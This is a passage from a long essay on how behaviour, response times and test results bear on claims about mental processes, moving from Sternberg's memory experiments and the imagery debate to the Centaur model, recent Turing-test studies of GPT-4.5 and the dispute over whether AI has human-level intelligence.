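The best-known use of response times is an experiment that Saul Sternberg published in 1966. He showed people between one and six digits, one after another, and then a test digit. They pulled one lever if the test digit had been in the list and another if it had not. They made very few mistakes, so their answers alone revealed almost nothing about their method. But the average response time for a list of *n* digits was close to

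397 + 38*n* milliseconds,

which is about 435 milliseconds for one digit and 625 for six. Sternberg inferred that people compare the test digit with the remembered digits one at a time, at 38 milliseconds per comparison. The other 397 milliseconds would cover everything else, such as recognising the test digit and moving the lever.

Sternberg also concluded that people go through the whole list even after finding a match, because the times for "yes" and "no" rose at the same rate as the list grew. If people stopped at a match, a "no" would still take *n* comparisons, but a "yes" would take only (*n* + 1)/2 on average. The time for "yes" would then rise by only 19 milliseconds per digit, half the rate for "no".

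Beginning in 1971, the mathematical psychologist James Townsend showed that a parallel process can produce the same times. Suppose that all the comparisons start at once but share a fixed amount of processing capacity. If there are six, each runs at a sixth of full speed, and whenever one finishes, the rest divide up its share. Suppose also that a comparison is equally likely to finish at any moment, however long it has been running. The first of the six then takes as long to finish, on average, as a single comparison running at full speed. The remaining five each run at a fifth of full speed, so the average wait for the next to finish is the same, and so on to the last.

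| Digits in the list | One at a time | All at once, sharing capacity | All at once, each at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 ms | 38 ms | 38 ms |
| 2 | 76 ms | 76 ms | 57 ms |
| 4 | 152 ms | 152 ms | 79 ms |
| 6 | 228 ms | 228 ms | 93 ms |

Sternberg's straight line counts against the process in the last column, where each extra digit adds less time than the one before. It does not distinguish between the processes in the middle two columns. If the serial process takes the digits in random order and its comparison times vary in the same way, both processes produce the same distribution of response times, as well as the same averages, so more trials of this kind could not tell them apart.

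In 1995 Townsend and Nozawa described a method for distinguishing serial from parallel processing, in which the experimenter slows one of two comparisons, then the other, then both. If a normal comparison takes 40 milliseconds and a harder one takes 60, a serial process needs 80 milliseconds for two normal comparisons, 100 if one is harder and 120 if both are. A parallel process that runs both at full speed needs 40, 60 and 60, because the two delays overlap.

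But the method assumes that making one comparison harder doesn't change the speed of the other. If the two share capacity, a harder comparison uses its share for longer, and the totals are again 80, 100 and 120. So the experimenter needs an independent reason to think the comparisons don't share capacity.

### Pictures or sentences

A similar problem arose in research on mental images. In a 1971 experiment by Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler, people judged whether two drawings showed the same object at different angles. Their response times rose in a straight line with the angle between the objects, as if they were turning one object in their heads. In 1978 Stephen Kosslyn and colleagues asked people to memorise a map of an island with seven marked places, picture it, and move their attention from one place to another. The time they took rose almost exactly in proportion to the distance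 between the places.

Kosslyn concluded that mental images are like pictures, with parts that correspond to parts of the object and preserve their spatial relations. Pylyshyn held that the mind stores this information in sentence-like descriptions.

John Anderson argued in 1978 that behaviour could not settle the matter. An experiment always tests a form of storage together with the processes that use it, and a change in one can make up for a change in the other. For example, one system might store the island as a grid and another as sentences such as "the well is at column 2, row 5". Moving attention one square to the right in the grid corresponds to adding 1 to the column number in a sentence. If the second system can change a number by only 1 at a time, it too will take longer over longer distances.

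Anderson generalised this. Suppose every state of the first system translates into a state of the second and back without loss. For each operation in the first system, one can then define an operation in the second that translates the state back, performs the original operation and translates the result, so the two systems give the same outputs. Anderson thought physiological evidence or considerations such as simplicity might still decide between them.

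Frederick Hayes-Roth and Pylyshyn both published replies in 1979. Both argued, among other things, that matching outputs does not guarantee matching times. Translating between formats takes time, and an operation that is quick in one format may be slow in the other. Pylyshyn also wanted theorists to keep one fixed architecture for every task instead of choosing new processes to fit each result. Under that rule, the sentence system cannot move in steps of 1 on the map and jump freely in other tasks.

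These replies weaken Anderson's conclusion more than his construction. They give good reasons to prefer the other theory, since an imitation may be slow, contrived or hard to extend. But they don't show that an imitation is impossible, especially if its designer is also allowed to choose which operations are basic.

Pylyshyn also used his test of beliefs against Kosslyn. In experiments he reported in 1981, people imagined a light going out at one place on a map and coming on at another, and distance no longer affected how long they took. He inferred that people in Kosslyn's experiment took longer to scan longer distances because they knew that real scanning takes longer, not because their images have a fixed spatial structure. Kosslyn's defenders can answer that people imagining the lights never scanned the image. The debate has gone on for decades, and later work has drawn increasingly on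 brain imaging.

### When times count as outputs

All the evidence in these experiments is behaviour, including response times, slips in addition and remarks made while thinking aloud. Whether two systems have the same mapping therefore depends on which behaviour the mapping includes. The giant table and the flipping bit are equivalent if it includes only answers, but they may not be if it also includes response times, since the flipping machine takes twice as long over 64 bits as over 32, while a table might take the same time over both.

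Someone who thinks that a mapping settles everything about cognition could therefore accept all of Sternberg's data and say that he had measured more of the mapping. Townsend's example is a problem for this position, because his two processes also produce the same response times. A fuller record rules out some candidate processes, but Moore's result about hidden states still applies to it.

Response times also reveal an algorithm only if they are by-products of the computation. An engineer could add delays to the lookup table, as McDermott did when he added timing to Aunt Bertha's replies. This is a minor worry with people, since hardly anyone could fake a slope of 38 milliseconds per digit, but it is a serious one with a machine trained to copy people.

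### Centaur

The most ambitious machine of that kind is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They started with Llama, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and trained a small set of added parameters on a collection of psychology experiments called Psych-101. Psych-101 contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments, written as text. In a typical record, someone pressed C and lost 8 points, then pressed B and got 0. Centaur learned to predict which key the person would press next.

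Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They scored each model by the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice the person made, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the extra training 0.58, and a collection of models psychologists had designed for particular tasks 0.56. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 64%, 56% and 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the team had one to compare.

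Centaur also did well on material outside its training data. One experiment replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, and another added a third option to a two-option gambling task. Centaur predicted people's behavior better than competing models in both. It also did better than Llama at predicting people's behavior on logical reasoning problems, a subject that Binz and colleagues had kept out of the training data.

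Musslick (2025) points out that a model may predict a person's next response from that person's earlier ones and yet fail to produce plausible behaviour by itself. Binz and colleagues tested this on three tasks by feeding Centaur its own choices. In a task with two slot machines to choose between, Centaur earned 54.12 points on average and people earned 52.78. It also explored the option it had less information about roughly as much as people did.

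Centaur can also help predict response times. People tend to take longer when a choice is more uncertain, and *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* reports that a statistical model based on Centaur's uncertainty explained 87% of the variation in people's times, against 77% for one based on the specialised models. But this is not Sternberg's kind of evidence about Centaur, because it relates people's times to the probabilities Centaur gives and doesn't use the time Centaur's own computation takes.

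### What the predictions depend on

If Centaur predicts people by following the task as they do, taking the task away should ruin its predictions. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu, 2025) first raised the suspicion that it doesn't follow the task. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) then tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had predicted people best. They deleted the instructions in one condition, deleted everything except the person's key presses in another, and replaced the instructions with an order to always output J in the third.

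Centaur's predictions got worse in every condition, so it had been using some of the information Liu and Ding removed. But it still beat the specialised models on all four tasks without instructions or with the misleading ones, and on two tasks with only the record of key presses. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical patterns, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate responses.

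The condition with only key presses supports them best. If a model can beat psychologists' theories without any information about what people saw or won, then beating those theories is weak evidence that it has grasped the task. The order to output J is harder to interpret. The text after it describes a person who plainly isn't always pressing J, and Centaur's job is to predict that person's choices. A human reader with the same job might ignore the order too. Deleting the instructions still leaves descriptions of the choices and their results, and a reader could often work out the task from those.

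Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, removed information more selectively. They trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101. In 27 experiments, they substituted generic wording for what participants saw and the results they received. This kept the format of the text and the record of choices, but destroyed 75.7% of the information the models had learned and made their predictions worse than chance. Changing the order of the trials made no difference in a task with independent trials, but it did in one where earlier responses determined what came next.

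So models of this kind use the content of the task, at least when it is available. This is compatible with Liu and Ding's finding that Centaur could fall back on other cues in four tasks, and the models may still use the content differently from people. Oh and Gobet regard their models as estimates of how predictable behaviour is, which psychologists can use as a benchmark for proper theories, rather than as theories themselves. Models with as few as 600 million parameters matched Oh and Gobet's reproduction of Centaur on new participants, though larger ones did clearly better on new experiments.

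Other critics argue that even accurate prediction would not amount to a theory of cognition. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, describes Centaur as a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, looked at a task in which people choose a spaceship and then an alien to ask for treasure. Language models that had no training on the task, but could look up a description of its structure, came close to Centaur's fit. If models prepared so differently predict people's choices about equally well, the fit can't show that any one of them works as people do.

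In *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026) apply Pylyshyn's standard to Centaur. They imagine a demon that can identify the exact procedure an agent uses in any experiment. People follow different procedures in a memory test and a gambling task, but in both, Centaur reads a text about someone in an experiment and predicts how it continues. The demon would therefore find no difference between Centaur's procedures in any of the 12,720 possible pairs of Psych-101's experiments.

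The argument is right about Centaur's job but very coarse about its procedure. At a similar level of detail, a computer playing chess and one calculating wages do the same thing, since both fetch an instruction, carry it out and fetch the next. Centaur may process text about memory differently from text about gambling, and finding out would require evidence from inside the network.

Centaur may also fail to match people in its outputs. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested its short-term memory and found that it could recall up to 256 digits, according to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*. People usually recall about seven. Weak equivalence requires the whole mapping to match, so one such mismatch rules it out, however well Centaur predicts ordinary experiments.

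Binz had accepted part of the criticism before Liu and Ding published their tests. In July 2025, he told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur did not yet point to a new theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box". He hoped it would serve as a benchmark for new theories.

In an example from his team's article, people chose between two products using four experts' ratings. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, suggested that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. That rule predicted choices better than earlier theories but worse than Centaur. Binz and colleagues looked at the choices that only Centaur had predicted and saw that people sometimes sided with the reliable expert against the majority. A new rule that weighed both the number of positive ratings and the experts' reliability predicted choices as well as Centaur did, and psychologists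 could understand it. The new rule explains the choices, and Centaur helped researchers find it by showing that the first rule was incomplete.

Two members of the Centaur team, Milena Rmus and Thomas Griffiths, later studied process themselves. In *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) gave 30 short tasks to 97 people and three AI models. (Three of the four researchers work at a company called Proof of Human.) People and machines scored about equally well on 13 of the tasks. The researchers then looked at details such as the order in which someone clicked on pictures, or how often someone repeated a choice after winning. On the 13 tasks, a classifier using such details ranked a randomly chosen person as more human than a randomly chosen machine run 88% of the time. Using scores alone, the figure was 55%, close to the 50%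 expected by chance.

Rmus and colleagues compared Centaur with people on three tasks that can be presented as text. The classifier labeled 44% of Centaur's runs as human, compared with at most 20% for the AI models without such training. When the researchers trained other models directly on the details the classifier used, the figure rose to 66% on average, but it fell to 20% when they tested those models on a different task.

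What Rmus and colleagues call process is a more detailed record of behaviour, with individual clicks and choices instead of totals. This record is good evidence that people and machines solved the tasks differently. A match between their clicks and choices would be much weaker evidence that they solved the tasks in the same way, because the training made models look more human by rewarding those details.

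### Seven features of process

Pylyshyn's standard may also ask for too much. A brain and a language model are unlikely ever to share an algorithm and a set of basic operations, so the standard rejects every such model without distinguishing between them. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, propose a grade of equivalence between his two. Confusingly, they call the new grade "strong" and rename Pylyshyn's strong equivalence "hard". Two systems meet the middle grade to the extent that they share seven features of process, however each system realises them:

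- producing attempts and revising them after failure;
- returning to the same material over time and building on earlier attempts;
- tolerating uncertainty instead of settling on an answer too soon;
- changing course when the material resists, as a proof or a canvas may;
- judging which problems are worth pursuing;
- answering to other people who challenge the work;
- changing, through the work, as a practitioner.

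Richardson and colleagues hold that intelligence consists of this activity and that a finished proof or painting is only its trace. They find parts of the same cycle in a swarm of honeybees choosing a nest site, where scouts explore, advertise what they have found and suppress support for rival sites. They consider Centaur at most weakly equivalent to people, with some similarity in process. They also examined nine kinds of AI agent and judged that none sets its own problem.

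It isn't obvious whether the seven features belong to a system's mechanism or to its behaviour over a long period. Richardson and colleagues say all seven are observable in behaviour and propose "process audits" that score a person's spoken thoughts and a machine's record of its steps. One audit tests whether the solver notices that a problem gives too little information to solve it. Another tests whether the solver repeats its earlier mistakes when it returns to a problem in a later session without its stored record of the first.

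If only such scores mattered, the features would be patterns in a very long input-output mapping. A lookup table that covered months of work instead of an hour's conversation could include every false start, doubt and revision of the person it copied. Removing the machine's record of the first session might reveal that it uses a table, since it has to keep track of its place in the table. But someone would first have to decide whether the record of that place is a note the machine consults or part of the machine, and a transcript of its behaviour doesn't settle that.

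Richardson and colleagues would reject the lookup table. They distinguish solving a problem by trial and revision from looking up a stored answer, and systems that carry out a feature from those that only display it. For instance, an agent that rereads its old notes does not count as building on earlier attempts unless the agent itself carries something forward. These conditions concern a system's internal processes, but they are loose enough that a swarm and a scientist could both meet some of them. The proposal is therefore closer to a coarse functionalism than to behaviourism, and it treats a good audit score only as evidence that the right process is taking place.

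## Turing tests in practice and the case for judging by behaviour, 1966 to 2026

While psychologists were developing tests of process, most people who judged conversational machines had only the conversation as evidence. One early conversational machine was ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described in 1966. ELIZA searches a typed sentence for keywords and applies a rule for the highest-ranking one it finds. For "I am", one rule takes the words that follow, changes "my" to "your" and puts "How long have you been" in front. "I am worried about my exams" then becomes "How long have you been worried about your exams?" If the sentence contains no keyword, ELIZA uses a stock phrase such as "Please go on" or returns to something the user typed earlier.

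ELIZA's best-known script imitates a psychotherapist, a role Weizenbaum chose because a therapist can seem ignorant without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist asks to hear about boats, the patient assumes the question has a purpose. ELIZA also shows how little Shieber's argument against memorising machines rules out. Its few pages of rules give some reply to every possible sentence, though often a poor one, without storing any conversations.

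From 1991 to 2019, Hugh Loebner funded annual contests that offered prizes for the most human-like program. The first contest limited each program to one topic, and the winner, whose topic was whimsical conversation, convinced five of the ten judges that it was a person. In 2014 a program called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, convinced a third of the judges at an event in London. The organisers announced that it had passed the Turing test, but they had treated Turing's forecast for the year 2000 as if it were his pass mark. Both programs, much like ELIZA, played characters whose odd replies people could excuse.

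### People choose the machine

Language models did much better than earlier programs. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, participants talked for five minutes to one hidden partner and then said whether it was a person. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real people.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, then ran the three-party version that Turing had described. They released the results as a preprint in 2025 and published them in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a program side by side for five minutes, then had to pick out the person. According to Dolan's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (2026), the first study had 126 undergraduates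 and the second had 158 people recruited online. These 284 participants played 1,023 games.

Before each conversation, Jones and Bergen gave the language model one of two sets of instructions, called prompts. In one, they told the model only that it was taking part in a Turing test. In the other, they added the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang. In a later study with 205 new participants, the conversations lasted 15 minutes. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the program as the human.

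| Program | 5 minutes, with persona | 5 minutes, no persona | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | not tested | not tested | 59% (with persona) |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% | 56% (with persona) |
| ELIZA | not applicable | 23% | 17% |

An interrogator who guessed at random would mistake the program for the human half the time. When given a persona, GPT-4.5 was judged human significantly more often than the people it competed against, and there was no significant difference between LLaMa and the people it competed against.

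Even without the persona, interrogators identified GPT-4.5 correctly in only 64% of games and LLaMa in 62%, below the 70% limit in Turing's forecast for the year 2000. The models met the forecast about 25 years late, but they needed the persona to be judged human as often as real people were.

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. They would have picked a perfect imitation of the person in the other chat window only half the time, because they would have had nothing to go on. They must therefore have noticed some difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it, because GPT-4.5 matched their idea of how a person chats better than real people did.

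Most interrogators made small talk, asking about daily activities, opinions and feelings. They tended to judge as human whoever made small typing errors, lacked some piece of knowledge or answered directly without sounding too formal. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Benjamin Bergen points out that AI can already answer many questions faster and more accurately than people. He concludes that the Turing test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

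The results for the weaker programs support him. Interrogators picked ELIZA as the human in 23% of games and GPT-4o in 21%, although GPT-4o can write programs and solve mathematical problems and ELIZA cannot. But the result also reflects what people chose to ask. They were free to ask the sort of question Turing's examiner asked when he pressed a poet on why "a winter's day" would not do. The undergraduates did slightly better than the people recruited online, perhaps because they could ask about life on campus.

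### Which mapping is the machine's own?

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without changing the model. A prompt is simply the beginning of the text that the model receives as input. If *f* is the model's full mapping and *p* is a prompt, then

*f*ₚ(*x*) = *f*(*p* followed by *x*)

gives the model's response to any conversation *x* under that prompt. The two prompts therefore select different parts of the same mapping.

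Even without a persona, the model had a prompt that told it about the test, and its usual manner came from training, in which its developers decided what sort of reply to reward. This makes it hard to treat that part of *f* as the model's own behaviour and the rest as an act. The alternative is to attribute the whole of *f* to the model, which can then reply in either manner. On this view, *f*ₚ belongs to the larger system of model and prompt, and only that system passed the test.

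Benjamin Bergen suggests that the models can seem human but may not be able to work out what that would take. People worked it out for them, which recalls Block's complaint that all the intelligence of the lookup table belongs to its programmers. Here the complaint applies only to the choice of character. At Shieber's rate of five bits per word, a 1,000-word prompt contains about 5,000 bits, enough to store 100 ten-word replies. An interrogator's opening remark alone could take far more than 100 forms, so the model must have produced its replies in some other way. Turing also expected people to prepare the machine. He described one programmed to make deliberate arithmetic mistakes in the game.

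A critic in the comments on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* asks what "it" refers to in the question "Is it intelligent?" They see no natural reason to separate GPT-4 from GPT-5, or one user's conversation from another's. Input-output mappings give a partial answer, since GPT-4 and GPT-5 have different mappings, while two conversations with the same model are two input histories in one mapping. This identifies the systems that could be intelligent, but it doesn't settle whether the intelligence would belong to the model, to the model with its prompt or to the character the model plays.

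### The same evidence for machines as for people

Jones and Bergen caution that passing the test does not mean that a machine has human intelligence. In February 2026, four other researchers argued from a wider range of behaviour that AI already has human-level intelligence. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy, made the argument in a *Nature* comment titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*

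They use "general intelligence" to mean, roughly, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do. They don't require perfection or mastery of every field, since no person has either. They argue that people don't look inside one another's heads to check for understanding. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as saying "we infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving". They say the same should apply to machines, with evidence accumulating even though no single test is decisive.

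Erika Johnson's account of the article for the university describes three levels of evidence. The lowest is adequate conversation, as in a Turing test. The next includes winning gold medals at olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve. In February, Chen and his co-authors held that the best models had reached the lower two levels. By November, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) could also cite AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids, and a reported formalisation, in the proof checker Lean, of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which bears on the distribution of prime numbers.

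Much of the *Nature* article tries to distinguish what intelligence requires from what people happen to have. Language models confidently state falsehoods, but people have false memories. Models have no bodies, but people would call an alien intelligent even if they knew it only through radio messages. Models usually act only when given a task, but an oracle at Delphi that answered accurately would still count as intelligent even though it spoke only when consulted.

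Most of this argument concerns evidence, but Chen and colleagues go further in answering critics who say that language models have no model of the world. They say that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. On this definition, the input-output mapping settles whether a system has a model of the world. Ali Hasan, commenting at Daily Nous, objects that this conflicts with Searle's Chinese room and that they don't address the conflict. It also conflicts with Block's argument, because a table large enough to list all the right predictions would meet the definition. The comparison with people needs only the weaker claim that behaviour is good evidence.

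In the same discussion, the philosopher Tim Maudlin uses the lookup table to argue against the whole article. He also argues that good answers are stronger evidence of intelligence when they come from a person without a phone than from a machine, because we know that the person has a human brain and grew up among other people, and that engineers built the machine. He compares this to a shopper who can usually tell at a glance whether something in a grocer's shop grew on a plant. If the shopper learns that many people have spent years making imitation fruit, and that some of it may be on the shelves, a glance is no longer enough.

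This is a good reply to the charge of a double standard, because it is reasonable to consider everything one knows about where an output came from. But it doesn't establish that the evidence for machines is too weak. When another commenter asked whether any performance, however good, could persuade him by itself, Maudlin said no and gave the lookup table as proof. The table shows that performance cannot guarantee intelligence, but performance might still make intelligence very probable. Maudlin also says language models prove that an unintelligent system with generally good outputs can be smaller than the visible universe, but they would prove this only if we already knew that they were unintelligent.

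Chen and his co-authors also point out that people credit one another with general intelligence on far less evidence than language models have already provided. Whether the extra evidence makes up for what we know about its source depends on how likely a system without intelligence would be to perform as well.

### What "predicts the next token" explains

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, argues that this likelihood is high. He objects that Chen and his co-authors treat both people and language models as black boxes, when only people are. Scientists do not fully understand how the human mind produces behaviour, whereas engineers designed language models and know their operating principles, which he describes as the statistical optimisation of token prediction. He thinks this mechanism is enough to explain what the models do, so he sees no need to attribute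 understanding or intelligence to them. In his view, showing that a machine had general intelligence would require evidence that its known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour.

The phrase "predicts the next token" describes the goal of the main stage of training, which is to give a high probability to whatever token comes next, and the form of the model's output. It does not explain how the model gets from a text to those probabilities, so it specifies neither an algorithm nor a mechanism, in the sense of parts and activities that produce the outputs.

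Suppose engineers train a model on lines of text, each with a 64-bit string followed by "yes" if the number of 1s is odd and "no" if it is even. To predict the last word of every line, the model has to determine whether the number of 1s is odd or even. It could look up the string in a giant table, count the 1s, or flip a single bit each time it reads a 1. All three methods would predict the last word perfectly, and "it predicts the next token" would be true of a model using any of them.

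Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, reject the argument that language models cannot represent the world because they are trained only to predict words. A model might come to represent the world because doing so helps it predict text, and whether it does is something to investigate. Natural selection favours leaving descendants, but that does not explain how people do long division. One of their examples is a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. From its internal states, researchers could tell whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

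Vannacci's standard is also too demanding. What a program does always follows from the program, its inputs and any random choices it makes, so its mechanism always accounts for its behaviour. He says that general intelligence in machines is possible in principle, but his standard would exclude it in any machine that people fully understood. If neuroscientists one day traced every sentence someone spoke to the firing of neurons, the standard would also imply that the speaker had never understood anything, which nobody would conclude.

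Vannacci admits that the complexity of language models makes it hard to retrace the steps behind an output. Johnson quotes Leon Bergen as saying that researchers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded. The part of Vannacci's argument that still holds is close to Maudlin's. Because language models learn from human writing, they might give human-like answers without understanding. Researchers still need to find out whether that explanation is right for a given ability.

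### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett, who had studied under Ryle, held that a complete account of how a system works is compatible with saying that it has beliefs. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. To predict a chess computer's next move, one could calculate the currents in its circuits (the physical stance), work through its program (the design stance), or assume that it wants to win, knows the rules and will choose a good move (the intentional stance). In "True Believers" (1981), he argued that to have beliefs is to be a system for which the intentional stance reliably predicts a wide variety of behaviour.

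Dennett imagined Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. They foresee every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords during an order for 500 shares of General Motors. But the broker could have placed the order with countless other movements and had the same effect on the market. Dennett says that if the Martians do not see this, they have missed something real, even though none of their predictions was wrong.

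"Real Patterns" (1991) explains what Dennett meant by "real". Imagine a grid of 900 dots in black and white stripes, with nine dots the wrong colour. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Giving a short rule for the stripes and then the positions of the nine errors, at ten bits each, takes 90 bits plus the length of the rule. The pattern is real because this shorter description exists, even if nobody has noticed it. If each dot had an even chance of being wrong, the rule would save nothing. For Dennett, beliefs and desires are patterns of this kind in behaviour. They allow useful predictions from very little information, at the expense of some errors. He accepted that two observers might find different patterns in the same behaviour by tolerating different errors, with no further fact to decide between them.

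Dennett's theory is about what it is to have beliefs, as well as what counts as evidence for them. It applies awkwardly to a language model with a persona. One could predict many of GPT-4.5's replies by treating it as a shy young person with opinions about music, or as a system that plays whatever character its prompt describes. The second description covers more of the input-output mapping, since it still works when someone changes the prompt. This is one reason to attribute the shy person's beliefs to the character and not to the model. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly think that whether models have beliefs and desires depends on whether their outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation. They find the models' behaviour in games suggestive but inconclusive.

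The lookup-table machine is a harder case. For an hour, we can predict its replies as well as Aunt Bertha's by assuming it has her beliefs, so the theory seems to imply that it does have them. Dennett's requirement that an intelligent system avoid an exponential explosion would exclude the machine, but that requirement concerns how a system works, and we can predict a system's behaviour from the intentional stance whether or not the system meets it.

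### Behaviour as evidence of a hidden process

In *Beyond computational equivalence*, Palminteri and Wu (2026) defend judging minds by behaviour without claiming that a mind consists of behaviour. They write about consciousness but intend their reasoning to apply to other hidden mental processes too. Psychologists observe choices, response times and spoken reports, and posit processes such as attention to explain them. Palminteri and Wu propose doing the same for machines. Under their "behavioural inference principle", one attributes a process to a machine if doing so helps explain and predict its behaviour.

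They express this with Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability of a process C after someone has observed behaviour B:

P(C | B) = P(B | C) × P(C) / P(B).

P(C) is the probability before the observation, P(B | C) is the probability of the behaviour if the process is present, and P(B) is its probability whether or not the process is present. Suppose, for illustration, that someone starts by giving a machine a 1% chance of having C. If the behaviour is 50 times as likely with C as without it, observing it raises the chance to 34%. A second, independent result of the same strength raises it to 96%. But if training on human conversations makes the behaviour almost as likely without C, so that the ratio is only 1.2, the first result raises the chance to just 1.2%. Maudlin and his opponents could therefore both be reasoning correctly from different estimates.

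Palminteri and Wu set the starting probability of consciousness at 1 for other people, so a little behaviour is enough to judge them conscious. They set it low for language models, which are physically very unlike any being known to be conscious. Until recently, only conscious beings could hold a full conversation, so fluent conversation might have been strong evidence of consciousness. It is weaker evidence now that language models have made such conversations common. Palminteri and Wu defend judging by behaviour, but they conclude that current models are very probably not conscious.

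They also deny that similar behaviour is enough by itself. Training can reward any familiar sign of a process, so a model may show the sign without having the process. They therefore want a hypothesis about how the process works and tests designed to detect it, much as Sternberg used response times to test a hypothesis about how people search their memories. Small talk would be a poor test, since a model has learned from so much of it.

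Their answer to the lookup table and the Chinese room is less convincing. They say that neither could reply quickly enough, so a scientist could reject both on behavioural grounds. The reply about the table resembles Shieber's, but they describe the table's memory and search time as infinite, when a table for an hour's conversation is finite. The speed objection is weak against the Chinese room. A clerk who performed two operations for each of LLaMa-3.1-405B's 405 billion parameters, at one operation per second, would need about 26,000 years to produce one token. A computer following the same rules can answer in moments, so the slowness is due to the clerk. Searle's argument was about what following the rules could achieve at any speed.

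Palminteri and Wu, unlike Vannacci, consider language models as opaque as brains, because nobody can work out the models' high-level processes from their billions of parameters. This is a large part of their case for relying on behaviour. They would directly compare the computations of a system as transparent as the chess computer Deep Blue with those of the mind. They expect such comparisons to become more feasible for language models as researchers learn to explain them, so the case for relying on behaviour alone may weaken.

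### Exams designed for people

Arguments from behaviour also have to infer the rest of the mapping from a sample of answers. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains that this usually works for people because they misunderstand a concept in only a few, predictable ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a short exam can reveal the mistake.

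"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" treats an interpretation of a concept as a function that marks each relevant example as valid or invalid. A keystone is a smallest set of questions that no person could answer correctly without having the correct interpretation. A machine has potemkin understanding if it answers the keystone questions correctly but its interpretation is wrong for some other example. The name refers to Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them. A keystone for people is sure to work for machines only if machines cannot misunderstand the concept in ways that people never do.

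Suppose the task is to say whether a four-bit string has an odd or even number of 1s. For a tester who knows that only the number of 1s can matter, five strings, one for each possible count, form a keystone, meaning that correct answers to them are enough to identify the function. Without that knowledge, the same five answers fit 2^11 = 2,048 functions, because each of the other 11 strings could have either answer.

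To look for potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven language models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. They were then tested on using the concepts they had defined correctly. On average, they failed 40% of the time when producing examples and 40% of the time when editing them. They also got about 27.5% of yes-or-no questions about whether something was an example wrong, where guessing would get 50% wrong. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not follow it, and then correctly answered that they did not rhyme.

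Some models also gave inconsistent answers. Each model had to produce either an example or a non-example of a concept, then classify its own answer in a separate conversation. The classification contradicted the earlier answer about 32% of the time for GPT-4o and about 1.5% for o3-mini. A single mistaken interpretation cannot explain GPT-4o's result, because the model applied different standards when it wrote and when it judged.

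The comparison with people is the weaker part of the study. Mancoridis and colleagues inferred from examples that someone who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, but they did not give people the same tasks. Many students can define an equilibrium in game theory and fail to find one, so a correct definition may not be enough to show understanding in people either. To allow for this, the researchers simulated longer exams that required several correct yes-or-no answers as well as a definition. The models' success on further questions improved only modestly.

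All of this evidence of misunderstanding comes from behaviour. A follower of Ryle, who judges a marksman by many shots, could accept it and say that the models had failed on more of the inputs that matter. The results count against the narrower practice of giving a machine an exam designed for people and crediting it with everything a person with the same mark would know. Chen and his co-authors' argument is open to this objection where it relies on medals and expert examinations, but less so where it relies on a wide range of tasks.

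### Right once and right every time

Asking a model each question only once may also not show how often it would answer correctly. To measure this, Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote 136 families of four similar questions that most people find easy. One question asks how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Eighteen language models, most of them released after the questions were written, answered each question six times without using tools. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. The researchers estimated that if these five models answered each question in a family four times, they would get all 16 answers right 85.8% of the time on average.

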